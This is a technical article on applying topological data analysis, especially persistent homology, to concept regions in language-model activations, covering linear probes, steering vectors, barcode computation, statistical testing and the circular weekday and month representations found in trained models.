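# Topological data analysis of concept regions in neural network activations

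## Concept regions, linear probes and steering vectors

Topological data analysis describes the shape of a set of points, including how many pieces the set has, whether it encloses holes, and at what scale these features appear. A neural network processes an input by computing long lists of numbers, and each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Inputs that share a concept, such as sentences with positive sentiment, produce a cloud of points in this space.

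Interpretability research has two standard tools that work on such clouds of activations. A linear probe detects a concept by dividing the space with a single flat boundary, and a steering vector strengthens a concept by moving every point in the same direction. Both need little compute and often work, but they fail on some concepts, and it is hard to predict which. One possible explanation is the cloud's shape. A flat boundary or a single direction is a poor fit for a cloud that bends, surrounds a hole or comes in several pieces. If that misfit causes the failures, measuring the shape first should help predict them.

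### Activations and the clouds they form

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector, using the other tokens as context, and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

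An activation is the vector that a network holds at one layer for one input or token. Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so every token produces 32 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. A concept region is the set of activations that inputs expressing a given concept produce at a given layer. Because unlimited inputs could express a concept, researchers can observe only a finite sample of its region, called a point cloud. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) argue in *Topology of deep neural networks* that understanding a network that recognises cats requires following the whole set of cat images through the layers, rather than the path of a single image.

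Getting a cloud requires labelled inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses short-sightedness about rewards as an example concept. A multiple-choice question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun runs it through the model twice, once with the letter for the immediate 10 dollars filled in as the answer and once with the letter for the delayed 100 dollars, and records the layer-13 activation at that letter each time. Repeating this for 250 questions gives 250 activations with the concept and 250 without. The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the last letter, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what is particular to the question. The 250 differences form a third cloud, the displacement cloud. These differences still include the effect of the letter itself, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues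 (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, address by randomising which letter stands for which option.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe as a kind of thermometer for networks. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained the classifiers separately, so that the measurement could not disturb the network. For a yes-or-no concept the probe computes

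w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned offset. A positive result means "concept present" and a negative one "concept absent". The points where the sum equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat sheet with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A probe's accuracy therefore measures linear separability: how nearly one hyperplane puts the two sets on opposite sides.

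In ResNet-50, an image network, the linear probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block probed, decreasing at almost every step. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information about the image. Deeper layers therefore hold the same information or less, but arranged so that a hyperplane can separate the classes more accurately. In that sense, a probe's error is a crude measure of the shape of the activations.

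A probe's score is meaningful only on examples it was not trained on. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can correctly separate 500 points in general position under any labelling, even a random one. Perfect separation of so few points therefore gives no information about the region they come from.

### Changing a concept with a steering vector

The usual steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

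The vector v is also the mean of the displacement cloud, since the mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the means. Shuffling the pairs leaves v unchanged but alters the cloud, so the pairing matters when measuring the cloud's shape. Steering adds αv to the activation at the chosen layer while the model is running, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

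Tan and colleagues introduced a measure of steering success that later work has mostly kept. For each multiple-choice test prompt, they calculate the logit advantage, which is the logit of the answer that expresses the concept minus the logit of the other answer. They average this advantage over the prompts at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line to the seven averages. The slope of the line is called the steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of steering strength adds about 2 to the logit advantage, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by e², or roughly 7. A slope of zero means that the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means that it lowers the advantage.

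The weights w and the vector v are both lists of 4,096 numbers, but they are different things, not two estimates of one "concept direction". Braun draws a case where the two clouds overlap heavily along the line through their means while a tilted hyperplane separates them well. In linear discriminant analysis, a classical way of choosing a probe, w is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ describes how the points scatter around their own means. The two directions coincide when the scatter is equal in all directions and in general differ when it isn't. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if one re-expresses all activations in new coordinates through an invertible matrix A, a steering vector becomes Av, while the probe weights must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same answers. Converting one into the other requires choosing how to measure lengths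 and angles, and the network does not determine that choice.

The difference between probes and steering vectors affects how many features a layer can hold. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) models an activation as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A probe for "cat" then works if it is nearly at right angles to the vectors of all other features, such as "happy", even if it doesn't point along the cat vector. If there are m possible features, at most k are active at once, and any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to recover them all. The paper proves that linear decoding needs a number that grows nearly as k². A layer whose width falls between these two figures can give every feature its own direction, which steering needs, but interference spoils the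 linear readout of some features. In practice, a direction can also work as a probe but fail to steer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found directions that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts but had almost no effect on the targeted behaviour when added to the activations.

### The linear representation hypothesis

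Linear probes and steering vectors both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and separates a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it allows any given feature to be an exception. Lee and colleagues propose replacing both versions with claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. They also propose distinguishing the claim that a feature is linearly decodable from the claim that the model uses it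 to produce its output.

For a single concept, then, the linear tools rest on two assumptions:

- Separability: some hyperplane has the concept region on one side and the activations without the concept on the other. The probe needs this.
- A shared direction: one vector v, added to any activation without the concept, moves it to where the later layers respond as if the concept were present. The steering vector needs this.

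Tan and colleagues observe that any smooth function is approximately linear at small scales, so success on inputs that resemble the training examples shows only local linearity. Using one shared direction for every example requires linearity across the whole region, which most of the evidence for the hypothesis does not show.

Whether either assumption holds can depend on how a researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes trained to distinguish "my" stones from "yours", where "me" is the player about to move, reached 99%. The likely reason is that a black stone is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so the black-stone region mixes two unlike parts. Both experiments used the same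 network, but changing the labels changed the shape of the regions.

Unreliable steering was the more pressing reason to look for a diagnostic. In 2024 Tan and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Steerability varied widely between concepts and between inputs for the same concept. For several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation came from the answer format, as some vectors worked better when the target answer was "B", even though the training data was balanced between the letters. Concepts that steered well in one model tended to do so in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that steerability depends more on the concept and its dataset than on the model. Tan and colleagues offer three explanations for the concepts that would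 not steer. The data may have been too small or too poor, the model may not represent the concept linearly, or the model may represent what looks like one behaviour as several separate ones. The last two are conjectures about the shape of the concept's representation that can be checked.

### Topology and geometry

Geometry describes a shape's distances, angles and curvature, while topology describes the properties that stay the same when the shape is stretched or bent without being torn or glued to itself. A circle and a long thin ellipse, for example, have the same topology but different geometry. Betti numbers are the simplest topological description: β0 counts connected components, β1 counts loops around a hole, and β2 counts enclosed voids.

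| Shape | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (filled in) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle (outline only) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate discs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sphere (hollow) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (hollow ring) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The torus has two independent loops, one the long way around the ring and one around the tube, and the void is the space inside the tube. A cloud of 250 separate points has 250 components and no loops, so its Betti numbers are useless for describing its shape unless nearby points are joined. This requires choosing how close two points must be to count as joined, and persistent homology repeats the calculation for every such distance.

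Linear separability is neither a purely metric nor a purely topological property. Stretching or shearing the whole space changes distances and angles but keeps hyperplanes flat, so linearly separable sets remain separable. Bending can destroy separability without changing the topology of either set. For example, a straight line can separate two discs that sit side by side, but not after one is bent into a crescent that wraps most of the way around the other, even though each still has the Betti numbers of a disc. Betti numbers alone therefore cannot determine whether a linear probe will work. At best, they correlate with probe failure strongly enough to be informative.

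### Intrinsic and linear dimension

Betti numbers also ignore dimension. A solid ring has the same ones as a circle (1, 1, 0), although the ring is a three-dimensional body and the circle a thin curve. Two further quantities fill this gap. The intrinsic dimension of a region is the number of coordinates needed locally to say where a point lies in it. The linear dimension is the number of flat directions needed to contain the region. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, since an angle fixes a point on it, and linear dimension two, since it fits in a plane but not on a line. Where a smooth, connected region has a linear dimension above its intrinsic dimension, the region must curve. (Estimating intrinsic dimension from a finite sample is a problem in its own right.)

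The days of the week show how a linear probe can succeed where a steering vector fails. If their seven activations sit in order around a circle, a straight line in the circle's plane can separate any one day from the other six, so a probe for Monday can succeed. A difference-of-means steering vector for "one day later" would pair each day with the next. Every day appears once as a starting point and once as an end point, so the two means are equal and the vector is zero. The step to the next day is regular, but it has no single direction. Yao and colleagues note that this two-dimensional structure is still linear in a wider sense because it occupies a flat plane, so showing that a concept has no single direction does not show that it is nonlinear.

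### A testable version of the question

Once a probe or steering vector has failed, almost any failure can be matched with some odd feature of the activation cloud. A fair test must therefore measure the cloud's shape first, using the activations that built the probe or vector, and then score failure on held-out inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) splits its data this way, using half of each dataset to build the vector and take the measurements, and the other half to test steerability.

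Shape measurements compete with much simpler methods. Braun uses two statistics that take a few lines of code: the average cosine similarity between the individual displacements and the steering vector, which is high when the displacements all point the same way, and the distance between the two clouds' means along the steering line, divided by the clouds' spread. Shape measurements are even harder to justify for probes, because training a probe and checking it on held-out examples takes so little effort. They are worth having there only if they explain a failure or predict one on unfamiliar inputs. The samples are also small, since each concept counts as one observation however many activations its cloud contains, and the steering studies above cover about 40 datasets each. With so few cases and many shape measurements to choose from, one may look predictive by luck.

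We need to establish whether a measurement of holes, pieces, curvature or dimension, taken before use, predicts where a probe or steering vector will fail. We also need to establish whether the measurement improves a prediction that already uses the simpler statistics.

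## How persistent homology measures the shape of a point cloud

Persistent homology joins points that lie within a threshold distance of each other, increases that threshold from zero, and records the range of thresholds over which each component, loop or void exists. It uses only the distances between pairs of points, so the procedure is the same in 4,096 dimensions as in two.

### From points to a barcode

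The method has five steps:

1. Choose the points and a distance between them. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, for instance, take one activation per prompt, at the prompt's last token and at a fixed layer.
2. Choose a scale ε and draw an edge between every two points no more than ε apart.
3. Fill in a triangle wherever three points all have edges to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four do, and so on. These building blocks are simplices, and together they form the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε.
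4. Raise ε. No simplex ever disappears, so each complex contains all the earlier ones. The growing sequence is the Vietoris–Rips filtration.
5. Record the scale at which each feature appears (its birth) and the scale at which it vanishes (its death).

A barcode shows each feature as a bar running from birth to death. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other, so long-lived features lie far from the diagonal.

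H0 bars represent connected components. At ε = 0 every point is its own component, so a cloud of N points starts with N bars. Each merger ends one bar, and the last bar never ends. H1 bars represent loops, which begin when edges close a ring around an empty space and end when triangles fill that space. H2 bars represent voids, which begin when triangles enclose a hollow and end when tetrahedra fill it. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) computes only H0 for image and text classifiers. It argues that H0 shows how classes separate and merge, while a loop describes the shape of a single class's cloud.

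Loops can be counted with linear algebra. A cycle is a set of edges such that each point touches an even number of them. A graph with V points, E edges and β0 components has E − V + β0 independent cycles. Subtracting the number of independent cycles formed from the boundaries of filled triangles leaves β1, the number of loops.

### Seven points on a circle

Suppose seven points are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two points k steps apart is 2·sin(πk/7), so the only distances are 0.868, 1.564 and 1.950. The complex changes only at these scales.

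| Scale ε | Edges | Triangles | Independent cycles | Cycles that triangles fill | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.868 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.868 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.564 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.950 | 21 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

At scale 0.868, each point gains edges to its two neighbours. Six of the seven H0 bars end there, and the ring closes, so one H1 bar begins. At 1.564, seven triangles appear, but they form a band around the ring and leave the middle open. At 1.950, every point has an edge to every other, and triangles fill the loop. The loop's bar therefore runs from 0.868 to 1.950 and has length 1.082.

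*The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) proves a theorem that covers any number of equally spaced points. If each of n points has edges to its k nearest neighbours on either side, the loop exists as long as k/n is below one third. For a densely sampled circle, the loop disappears at √3 ≈ 1.732, the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside. At larger scales, the complex acquires features that the circle doesn't have. With six points, for example, edges join all pairs except the three opposite ones at 1.732, forming a hollow octahedron. This produces an H2 bar from 1.732 to 2, even though a circle encloses no void.

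### Small movements, missing points and outliers

Suppose every point moves by at most δ. The distance between any two points then changes by at most 2δ, so any simplex present in the old cloud at scale ε is present in the new one by scale ε + 2δ, and vice versa. The stability theorem turns this into a guarantee about bars. It is possible to pair up the bars of the two barcodes so that no endpoint moves by more than 2δ, leaving unpaired only bars of length 4δ or less. *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (2024) gives the general form:

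d_b(barcode of X, barcode of Y) ≤ 2·d_GH(X, Y)

The left side is the bottleneck distance, which is the largest endpoint shift under the best pairing of bars, where an unpaired bar counts as a shift of half its length. The right side uses the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how much two shapes differ after the best alignment. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (2022) states the bound without the factor of 2, which is unnecessary if "scale" means half the distance between points.

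If each of the seven points moves by at most 0.05, the loop appears by 0.968 at the latest and lasts until at least 1.850. Its bar keeps a length of at least 0.88. Losing a point or gaining a stray one does far more damage:

| Cloud | Loop appears | Loop vanishes | Bar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven points | 0.868 | 1.950 | 1.082 |
| One point missing | 1.564 | 1.950 | 0.386 |
| Two neighbouring points missing | never | – | 0 |
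| Seven points and one at the centre | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.132 |

A missing point makes the loop appear later, because the ring cannot close until an edge spans the gap. A point at the centre makes the loop end earlier, because at scale 1 it has edges to all seven other points and the triangles between them cover the hole. Both cases are consistent with the theorem. The central point is one unit from its nearest neighbour, so the theorem allows endpoints to shift by as much as 2. Persistent homology is described as robust to noise because it tolerates small displacements of many points, but it is not robust to a few outliers.

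### H0 persistence is the length of a tree

The lengths of the finite H0 bars are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. If we add edges between pairs of points from shortest to longest, an edge ends an H0 bar exactly when it joins two separate components. Kruskal's algorithm builds the minimum spanning tree from these same edges, so a cloud of N points has N − 1 finite H0 bars. Ripser, the standard program for Vietoris–Rips barcodes, computes H0 this way (Bauer 2019, *Ripser*).

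Total H0 persistence, the sum of the finite bars, is then the length of the tree. For the seven points it is 6 × 0.868 ≈ 5.21. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses this total to choose a layer for steering and lists two exact properties: shifting the whole cloud leaves the total unchanged, and multiplying all coordinates by c multiplies the total by c.

Total H0 persistence thus largely measures the cloud's spread, which variance or the average distance between points would also capture. The individual edge lengths contain more information. A single edge much longer than the rest suggests two separate clumps or a lone outlier, which is why Nguyen and colleagues report the longest edge's share of the total. The distinction matters because some "topological" work on steering uses only H0. *Topological Steering* (2026), for example, computes H0 by default and H1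 only as an option.

H1 statistics are also related to spread. Fay and colleagues summarised each barcode with 41 numbers and found strong correlations between the H0 numbers and the H1 numbers. As a theoretical reason, they point to the close link between the scales at which components merge and the scales at which loops appear.

### Choices that change the barcode

The first choice is what counts as a point. *TIPS* (2026) builds a cloud from all the tokens of one question. A question with T tokens then has T − 1 finite H0 bars, so longer questions produce more bars regardless of topic. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) use the last token of each prompt and compare copies of a model that they fine-tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. When they pooled the final 16 tokens instead, the differences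 between the copies shrank substantially.

The layer matters partly because activations differ in size between layers, and bar lengths grow in proportion. Raw bar lengths therefore aren't comparable across layers or models. Dividing each bar's death value by its birth value makes bars comparable, because rescaling the cloud doesn't change this ratio.

Cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores their lengths. For the seven points, it changes the distances but keeps their order, so the same features appear at different scales. If the circle is instead centred three units from the origin, the points all lie within a narrow range of directions and the loop disappears. Cosine distance can also create a loop by turning a filled disc centred on the origin into a circle, because it ignores how far each point is from the centre. In *Beyond Explained Variance*,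 Marchetti (2026) analysed nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. Euclidean distance gave several loops of moderate persistence, and cosine distance gave a single dominant one. Marchetti takes this as evidence that the data form a ring. But about 94% of the variance in these centred data lies in a plane, so cosine distance would tend to produce a ring even from a filled disc.

Euclidean distance has the opposite weakness, since a few coordinates with large values can dominate it. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most variable coordinate of the hidden states has about 9% of the total variance on average, and up to 17% in some models. The top five together have about 19%. Each coordinate's share of the variance is also its share of the average squared distance between points. Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation,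 prevents this dominance but gives the same weight to coordinates that contain nothing relevant. When a researcher pools activations with and without the concept, a coordinate on which the two groups differ greatly has a large standard deviation, so standardising also shrinks the variation within each group along that coordinate. Nguyen and colleagues prove that separation between the groups affects their score in this way, even though tree length itself does not depend on the displacement between their means.

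Many studies first reduce the dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. *Topological Steering* projects the clouds with and without the concept onto 32 shared components, on the grounds that persistent homology in 4,096 dimensions is intractable. That reason is weak, because the dimension doesn't matter once the distances are known. Removing noise is a better reason, but PCA can also remove a loop that lies in low-variance directions.

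Sample size changes the barcode even when the underlying shape stays the same, so a fair comparison requires clouds with the same number of points. With 14 points on the circle instead of seven, the loop's bar runs from 0.445 to 1.802 instead of 0.868 to 1.950. Each H0 bar is about half as long, but total H0 persistence rises from 5.21 to 5.79.

### Nearly equal distances in high dimension

If each coordinate of each point contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two points grows by 2σ²d on average, where d is the number of dimensions. But the random variation in the distance stays near σ however large d becomes. In 4,096 dimensions, distances between points of pure noise vary by only about 1%.

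For the seven-point circle with σ = 0.25, adding the average noise term to each squared distance gives these approximate bars:

| Dimensions | Loop appears | Loop vanishes | Bar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.868 | 1.950 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 2.65 | 3.17 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 22.64 | 22.71 | 0.07 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the loop's expected bar is much shorter than the random variation of 0.25 in each distance, so the loop is undetectable. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, observed the same progression on densely sampled circles. In two dimensions, noise pushed points into the middle of the circle and the loop vanished earlier. In 20 dimensions the loop appeared later, and in 50 its bar could not be distinguished from spurious ones.

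*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the number of points stays fixed and the dimension d grows without limit, the error in the H0 bars grows in proportion to √d. Bars in higher degrees drift to ever larger scales while their lengths stay bounded. This is consistent with the stability theorem, because noise that is small in each coordinate can move a point a long way when it acts on thousands of coordinates.

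Malhotra and colleagues ran a Gaussian control that shows the effect at the size of real activation clouds. A structureless cloud with the same number of points and dimensions produced about 238 H1 bars. The persistence entropy of its H0 bars, which measures how evenly the total length is spread among them, was about 5.07. Each sample has 160 points and so 159 finite H0 bars, which makes the maximum entropy ln 159 ≈ 5.07. All the tree's edges were therefore almost equally long. The fine-tuned models had entropies close to this value, so entropy alone could hardly distinguish their activations from noise.

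Real activations do not fit the theorem's assumptions exactly. A network computes them deterministically, and the "noise" comes from everything in the input apart from the concept. This noise varies far more along some directions than others, so the number of dimensions that matter is smaller than 4,096.

Two remedies have some support. Hiraoka and colleagues project onto the leading principal components and rescale them to equal variance. They prove that this bounds the error, but not that the error vanishes, and the method requires knowing how many components the true shape occupies. Damrich and colleagues instead link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure the distance between two points by how long a random walk takes to travel between them. Two points are close if many short routes connect them, so one stray link has little effect. Shortest-path distance on the same graph,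 which Naitzat and colleagues used, is fragile because a single link across the circle can destroy the loop. The random-walk distances recovered known loops in synthetic data and in single-cell gene-expression data, but these results don't establish that they would do so for language-model activations.

### Testing whether a feature is real

A long bar is evidence of structure only if noise rarely produces one as long. The bootstrap estimates the effect of noise by redrawing the cloud many times from its own points, with replacement. *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (2013) describes the aim as finding a distance c such that the true diagram lies within bottleneck distance c of the estimated one with, say, 95% probability. A diagram within that distance can lack a bar only if the bar is at most 2c long, so only bars longer than 2c are significant. When applied directly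 to the seven-point circle, the test does not find the loop significant. About half of the redrawn clouds lack two neighbouring points and so have no loop, which raises 2c to the bar's own length of 1.082.

*Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (2013) bounds how far the sample may lie from the underlying shape, then uses the stability theorem to bound the error in the diagram. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) notes that such bounds are often conservative. It recommends bootstrapping the bottleneck distance directly, but the validity proof it cites covers diagrams built from a density estimate, not Vietoris–Rips diagrams. *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) gives a p-value for each feature, based on the conjecture that noise bars follow a universal distribution when suitably transformed.

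Permutation tests can check whether two groups of barcodes differ. Robinson and Turner, in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013), add up the distances between barcodes within each group, shuffle the group labels many times, and count how often the shuffled total is as small as the real one. A difference in spread alone can produce a significant result, so the test doesn't show that either group contains a loop.

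The test also assumes that the labels are interchangeable if there is no real difference, as *Beyond the Lower-Star Filtration* (2026) emphasises. Overlapping subsamples break this assumption because they are not independent. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 overlapping subsamples from each cloud and found that treating them as independent greatly inflated significance. They therefore permuted whole training runs, three for each of the three objectives. Nine runs allow 1,680 distinct groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0006. In the early phase of training, the p-values for differences between objectives ranged from 0.92 to 0.998. Fay and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations for each class from a test set of about 62,000 examples, so these subsamples must overlap heavily too.

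Another check compares the cloud with random data, and the choice of random data can decide the result. A round Gaussian cloud is too weak a benchmark, because real clouds are stretched along some directions and stretching alone changes the barcode. Topaz (2026), in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, draws points from a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix as the data and repeats the whole analysis on them. Topaz designed the test for Mapper, which summarises a cloud as a graph, but it also works for barcodes. If the real loop's bar is longer than 95% of those from the Gaussian clouds, variances and correlations alone are unlikely to explain it, though heavy tails or skewness still might. For activations, the benchmark also relies on a poor covariance estimate, because 250 points in 4,096 dimensions give a matrix that spans at most 249 directions.

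*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) shows how much the evidence for loops depends on the choice of null model. Loops in a gene model's embeddings exceeded those from one null model in 11 of 12 layers, but none of 24 tests was significant against a stricter null model that rewired the connections between points.

### Computing costs

Computing H0 takes little computation because it needs only the N(N − 1)/2 pairwise distances and a spanning tree, which take time proportional to N²d. H1 also requires triangles, and H2 requires tetrahedra as well. A cloud of 250 points has about 31,000 pairs, 2.6 million triangles and 159 million tetrahedra. A cloud of 4,096 points has about 11 billion triangles.

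Ripser can process these numbers of simplices because it recomputes them when needed instead of storing them all. In Bauer's benchmark, it computed barcodes up to H2 for 192 points on a sphere in 0.66 seconds with 116 MB of memory. An older program, Dionysus, took 596 seconds and 3.4 GB. For 2,000 points up to H1, Ripser took 2.4 seconds. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) describes Ripser++, a version for graphics processors, which Fay and colleagues used. Stopping the filtration at a maximum scale also reduces computation. With a cut-off of 0.15, Ripser processed 50,000 points on a torus in 117 seconds, but the deaths of features that persist past the cut-off remain unknown.

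Larger clouds need to be reduced to a subset of their points. Random subsampling usually leaves out rare outliers, but it also thins the sparse parts of a shape, where losing a point can delay or remove a loop. Landmark methods pick points that cover the cloud evenly, for example by repeatedly adding the point farthest from those already chosen. If every point lies within r of a landmark, the stability theorem guarantees that no bar's endpoint shifts by more than 2r. However, choosing the farthest point tends to select outliers, and one outlier in the wrong place can close a loop. In a high-dimensional cloud with nearly equal distances, r is almost as large as the typical distance between points, so the 2r bound is too loose to be much use.

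## Loops, tori and other topological features found in trained models

The best-studied loop in language models is the circle formed by activations for the days of the week. Researchers found this circle, like most known shapes of single concepts, by projecting activations onto a plane or testing a shape they had guessed, rather than by using persistent homology. They have used persistent homology mainly on sets of activations that mix many concepts, where a loop has no obvious meaning. The main exception is a study of small networks trained on arithmetic.

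### Finding the weekday and month circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that are never active together, such as indicators for different dog breeds. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates are dependent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and because no straight line contains most of its points.

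Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder that can use only a few vectors at a time tends to learn many similar vectors to reproduce a circle. The researchers therefore grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored each resulting point cloud for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the group for days ranked 9th, the group for twentieth-century years 15th, and the group for months 28th. Combining the scores differently moved the months group down to 105th. The scores narrowed the search, but the researchers had identified these circles by eye.

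The days and months appeared in calendar order. Seven points on a ring have 360 possible cyclic orders, counting mirror images as the same, and twelve points have almost 20 million, so the calendar order is unlikely to be due to chance. The circles are clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity and sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Topologically, a cone that extends to its tip has no loop, because any ring around it can slide to the tip and shrink to a point. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that the day and month circles look considerably distorted in three dimensions.

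Persistent homology may detect the weekday loop in the average activations for each day but miss it in individual activations. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between the averages for neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B. If the averages lay exactly on a circle of radius 1, these gaps would give a loop whose bar starts by 1.00 and lasts until at least 1.83. In 32,799 short web excerpts that end in a weekday, however, the typical scatter of individual activations around each day's average was 0.65 of the ring's radius. If that scatter is roughly Gaussian, several hundred activations lie within 0.3 radii of the centre, enough to fill the hole.

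Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts the activations for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven clusters appeared around the ring. Removing the effect of context can therefore reveal a loop that is invisible in raw activations.

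Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues applied persistent homology to the months as a demonstration in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave Mistral twelve prompts, each asking which month comes four months after a named one, and linked each activation to its two nearest neighbours at every layer. One loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14 at the month token, and another from layer 21 to layer 32 at the prompt's last token. However, linking twelve points this way creates at least twelve edges and therefore at least one cycle, which counts as a loop unless triangles fill it. Even a chance loop might last several layers, because each layer only adds an update to the previous activation. The same analysis on twelve unrelated words would show how often this happens.

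### Testing whether the model uses the circle

Engels and colleagues asked the models questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having the circles isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

Their intervention had three steps:

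1. Fit a linear map from the five leading principal components at the day's token to a circle on which the days are evenly spaced.
2. Replace the activation's position on that circle with the position of another day.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that information about the original day elsewhere cannot influence the answer.

In early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day of the week. The plane found by the autoencoder worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the new answer's logit to 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts. When Engels and colleagues reused both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still gave a lead of 2.32, but the directly fitted one had no effect.

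These results show that the plane carries enough information to specify the day. They do not show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses another method. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18 and later converts 14 to February. The evidence comes from moving activations between prompts:

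- When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. Its accuracy on such transplanted sums was comparable to its normal accuracy on months.
- In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

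At the last token, where the addition takes place, a circle for the answer is not reliably detectable until layers 22 to 25. The addition relies on 28 neurons that the model also uses for ordinary sums. These neurons represent numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. The weekday circle is therefore part of how this model represents the input and the answer, but the model uses different circles to calculate the answer.

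### A continuous ring or seven clusters

The average activations for the seven weekdays can lie on a circle even if the model does not use the points between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral does use these points, since "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation due to clock time, 99.8% lay outside the weekday plane. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along the direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

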